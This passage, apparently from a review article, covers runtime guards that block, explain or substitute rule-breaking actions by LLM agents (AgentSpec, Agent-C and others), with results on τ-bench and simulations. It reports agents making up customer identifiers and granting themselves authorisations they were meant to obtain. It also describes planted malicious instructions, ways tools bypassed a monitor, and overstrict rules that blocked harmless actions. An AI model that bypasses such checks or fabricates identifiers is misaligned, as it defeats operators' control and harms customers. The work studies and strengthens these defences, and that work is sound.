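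Stopping is the correct outcome when no available route meets the conditions. With a faulty protective step and no guard, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks but kept the protection in only 19, so its score for completion alone would be 100%. Ma and colleagues count protected completions separately and treat a stop as correct when the agent no longer has permission or no safe route remains.

Stopping too soon is also a problem. Gupta's agents, for example, gave up over a delay of a few seconds. Ordinary code can make much of the distinction between when to wait and when to stop. GitLab's rate-limit errors can include the required wait time, so the harness can wait that long and retry the protective step. If that fails, it can look for an approved substitute, and stop only if that fails too.

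The order of the steps matters too, because stopping halfway can itself cause harm. If an agent has to replace an old report with a new one, the harness should not let it delete the old report until a scan of the new one succeeds.

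## Experiments that block or replace rule-breaking actions

ARGUS keeps protections in place while an agent recovers from a broken tool. Similar guards can enforce a company's rules when every tool works, such as by blocking a refund that the policy forbids. The guard may then stop the run, send the agent the rule that applied, or replace the action with a permitted one. Reported results range from large gains in task success to almost no tasks completed within the rules.

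### Rules with an event, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such rules. A rule begins with an event, such as an agent being about to make a bank transfer. Next comes a condition that code can test, such as whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If the condition holds, the harness carries out the response, which in this example is to ask the user for confirmation. (AgentSpec uses the word "trigger" for the event alone, not for the whole test.)

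The language offers four responses: end the run (a safe stop), ask the user (a handover), have the model reconsider (a retry), or take an action fixed in advance (a backup action).

In a test with code, an agent received 750 risky requests and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The published figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw described in the request. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 of them, about one in six, run because they were harmless, even though every request was meant to be dangerous.

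The rules stopped a household robot from completing any hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without them, it completed up to 79% of these tasks, depending on the type of hazard. The share of safe tasks it completed fell modestly, from 58.6% to 54.3%, but the agent cannot recover from a false alarm if the response ends the run.

The driving test used backup actions. For example, when the vehicle in front came within ten metres, one rule applied fixed distances for following, yielding and overtaking, and the car kept driving. The car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. However, it was driven by Baidu's Apollo software rather than a language model, and the rules, which came from an earlier project, were designed for these scenarios.

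Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, while an average task took 10 to 25 seconds. Writing good rules was harder. OpenAI's o1 model wrote one rule that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant, and another that made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. With o1's rules, the car obeyed the law in only five of the eight scenarios.

### Rules about the order of actions

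Many business rules concern what must happen first. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. A simplified example is

Before( open order x, look up customer by email, result = owner of x )

This means the agent may open order x only if it has already looked up a customer by email and found the owner of x. Other kinds of rules require a later action or a sequence of actions, or restrict every use of a tool.

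Agent-C records each tool call, its result and the relevant facts from the database. After the model writes a new call, but before the harness executes it, Agent-C turns the record, the call and the rules into one logical formula. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the call counts as a violation.

Suppose a customer asks to return a camera, and the model writes a call to open the order before the agent has identified the customer. No later step could undo this violation, so Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another, with a penalty that discourages the same violation. The model might then look up the customer's email. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt and the run continues.

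This procedure avoids two problems with retries described earlier. The deleted call doesn't stay in the prompt, where it might encourage repetition, and the penalty makes an identical second answer less likely. But the procedure requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide. For their models, Agent-C sends the prompt again until a call passes. Both versions are a kind of retry, because the substitute comes from the same model that made the rejected call, so Agent-C needs no separate backup policy.

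Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce, as theory predicts. Agent-C can detect the missing action when the model tries to finish, but it can't make the model take that action, so the run ends with an error.

### Task success with and without Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. They also tested AgentSpec and DynaGuard with three open models. They set AgentSpec to block forbidden calls and return an error message. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy. The table shows the share of runs that followed the rules without enforcement, then the share that both completed the task and followed the rules under each system.

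| Model and tasks | Followed rules, no enforcement | Success, no enforcement | Success, DynaGuard | Success, AgentSpec | Success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 31.4% | 17.5% | 8.4% | 32.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | – | – | 80.5% |
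| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | – | – | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 26.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 30.7% | 14.7% | 24.0% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | – | – | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | – | – | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every run followed the rules, as intended. Success rates also rose for every model, by 18 to 35 percentage points for the open models.

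AgentSpec's blocking also raised success in all six comparisons, and once gave a better result than Agent-C's substitution. Blocking clearly lowered success only when a language model judged the calls in the retail tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of substitution, because the systems enforced the rules to different degrees. Between 14% and 35% of runs with AgentSpec still broke a rule.

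A cleaner comparison, using Qwen3-8B with two versions of Agent-C that enforced the same rules, suggests that how an agent arrives at a substitute action can affect results. The version that deleted the bad call and continued from there succeeded on 42.1% of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for the version that sent the whole prompt again. It also reduced the average amount of discarded text from 257 tokens to 18.

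For the two larger models, the gains of 1.5 to 4.8 points may not mean that more customers got what they wanted. Without enforcement, Sonnet 4.5 completed 76.5% of retail tasks within the rules and broke a rule in another 7.0% of runs, some of which may also have completed the task, so its total completion rate was between 76.5% and 83.5%. Its 80.5% rate with Agent-C falls inside that range.

The safety benefit was clearer when the simulated customer pushed for something forbidden. Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 5 of 17 such retail tasks without enforcement and in none with Agent-C. Enforcement also made tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 333 seconds without enforcement, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C.

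### Blocking with a reason

A few lines of ordinary code can achieve a similar gain if they check the right conditions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks for the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. One check reads the booking and blocks a cancellation if the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken make it ineligible. The harness then returns the reason for the block to the model, which continues the task.

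With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more dependable, as the share of tasks that succeeded in all five of the original runs rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain almost reaches zero.

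Blocking helped because the airline's software carries out forbidden changes instead of rejecting them. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking fails the task, but if the cancellation is blocked, it can still do the right thing. In retail, where the software itself rejects most forbidden changes, similar checks made no significant difference.

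The checks varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues evaluated these four checks and a fifth candidate by comparing each blocked action with the correct solution.

| Check | Blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record first? | 90 | 20 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 40 |
| Is the change allowed for a basic economy fare? | 18 | 3 |
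| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 0 |

Overall, about a fifth of the blocks stopped an action that was part of the correct solution. The baggage check was nearly always wrong, and success rose by 3 points when Reddy and colleagues removed it. But success rose by 4 points when they removed the passenger check, which had made no mistakes, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

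The cancellation check was especially useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the check solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without it solved it in at most one of 16. In another task, however, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same block and failed all five times. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks for the same tasks they tested them on, so the gain on new tasks might be smaller.

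### Why 94% interception left so few safe completions

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and drew a much more pessimistic conclusion about blocking. They report that one system intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. They rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single unreplicated study.

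*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In its strictest design, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and checked that action against the policy. After a rejection, the model read the criticism and tried again. If it rejected three proposals in one turn, the harness carried out the last one anyway.

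| Model and tasks | Completed, without → with checks | Completed within the rules, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

These agents almost never completed a task within the rules even without checks, and adding checks didn't lower that rate in any of the four settings. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless summarise the study as showing that enforcement reduces safe completion.

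The 94% interception rate comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where 93.7% of runs contained an identifier the model had made up. For instance, when one customer hesitated to share personal details, the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the software accepted this as identification. Made-up identifiers couldn't have appeared in nearly every run if the checker had stopped 94% of them, so the rate must cover a narrower set of violations.

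Blocked agents more often failed to find a safe way to finish than looked for other unsafe routes. Those that found no safe way looped or stalled until they ran out of turns. Sah and colleagues report such failures in nearly 85% of interventions. Dantas and colleagues attribute the result to agents looking for other unsafe routes, but the records don't support this as the main explanation. In over 95% of cases, the agent proposed something the checker accepted after a single rejection. Three rejections in a row happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs, so forced execution also explains little of the result.

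Even so, runs with a rejection but no tool errors completed the task 18.7% of the time, not much below the 21.3% for runs with neither. Runs with both a rejection and tool errors completed it 7.7% of the time. The two designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, which is a lot for such a small effect.

Sah and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a better check in which code verifies that every identifier came from an earlier tool result. On the same benchmark, Agent-C's exact rules let the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model complete about 40% of tasks within the rules. The two studies judged compliance differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the poor result came more from weak agents and a weak checker than from an unavoidable effect of enforcement.

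### A fixed planner that can use a refusal

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of enforcement by replacing the language model with a fixed program. In the simulation, this program arranges a medical evacuation and sends the casualty's record to a treatment facility. It always chooses the fastest option and isn't programmed with the rules about who may receive the record.

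The guard tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and checks where the data would go, whether the required steps came first, and what any free text says. If the action breaks a rule, the guard blocks it and gives the reason. The planner has a ready response to each type of reason. If the destination is wrong, it tries the next facility. If an authorisation is missing, it requests one and repeats the action.

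| Result over 400 missions | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |
| Delivered it within the rules | 23.0% | 85.0% |

The guard blocked at least one action in 308 missions, the same number that broke a rule without it. Of these, 248 (80.5%) still ended in a permitted delivery. The planner abandoned the other 60 because it could not reach a permitted facility, so failure was the correct outcome. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

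This is good evidence that an agent can still complete its task after an action is blocked, if it knows what to do next. It doesn't show how often a language model would know this. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) on 12 missions in each condition. When a malicious instruction had been planted, the agent reached a forbidden state in six missions without the guard and in none with it.

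Without a guard, the agent broke a rule in only one of the 12 missions that had no planted instruction. Yet the guard blocked an average of 4.6 actions per mission in this setting, more than the 2.4 it blocked under attack. Most of these blocks therefore occurred in missions where the agent would probably have broken no rule. Some of the blocked actions may have been real violations that had no consequences, and the agent could often try something else. But Kekatos and colleagues count only the blocks in these missions, not the deliveries the agent still made, so the effect on ordinary work is unknown.

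### Blocking, explaining and substituting

If the kitchen agent tries to serve soup after five seconds, a harness could block the action, block it and explain that the soup needs another 15 seconds, or carry out "wait" instead. The clearest results for each approach come from different agents and tasks.

| Response | Safety | Completion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and stop (AgentSpec, household robot) | Hazardous tasks completed: up to 79% → 0% | Safe tasks completed: 58.6% → 54.3% | Milliseconds per check |
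| Block and explain (Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini) | No wrongful cancellations get through the check | 29.6% → 42.0% | No model calls for the check, but the agent must plan again |
| Have the model write a substitute (Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, retail) | Runs within the rules: 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | About 44% more time |
| Use a fixed substitute (AgentSpec, driving) | Lawful in 8 of 8 scenarios | Not measured separately | Milliseconds per check, plus the substitute's own running time |

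The responses in the table can't be ranked because the experiments differ in many other ways. A fair test would apply the same rules to the same tasks and vary only what happens after a violation. Reddy and colleagues didn't compare their explanations with a bare refusal, so nobody knows how much the explanations contributed. The closest evidence comes from the ARGUS experiment, in which at least one model completed more tasks with explanations than with blocking alone.

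Every fallback action depends on a correct rule. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but also raise an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. In Kekatos and colleagues' rules, a mismatch between two ways of naming a destination made the guard block all 33 legitimate requests of a certain type. Their hand-written tests missed the error, and only randomly generated cases revealed it.

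The rule also has to cover every way the agent could produce the forbidden result. In the same system, three tools could store a patient record in a forbidden location without going through the destination check, and the agent could grant itself the authorisation it was supposed to obtain. Kekatos and colleagues fixed both problems and now test every tool that can store a record by trying to store one in a forbidden location.

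Blocking an action with an explanation also requires an agent that can act on the explanation. The fixed planner could do so because its programmers had listed the alternatives. If an agent is likely to get stuck and someone knows which actions are permitted, the harness can list a few in its message.

A substitute action, like any fallback, needs the same check as the action it replaces. Agent-C tests each new call against all the rules. For a robot, this check may not be enough, because conditions can change during an action. In simulations reported in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), actions continued unsafely in 22.2% of such cases when the system kept monitoring after approval, compared with 100% when it did not.

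A permitted substitute may also be something the user doesn't want. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks for a refund to a PayPal account, but the policy allows only the original credit card or an existing gift card. A harness could satisfy the rule by sending the refund to the credit card, but the customer might prefer to keep the goods. When the user should make the choice, the harness should block the refund and have the agent explain the options. Substituting an action without asking is better suited to cases like the undercooked soup, where waiting 15 seconds gives the user what they asked for.
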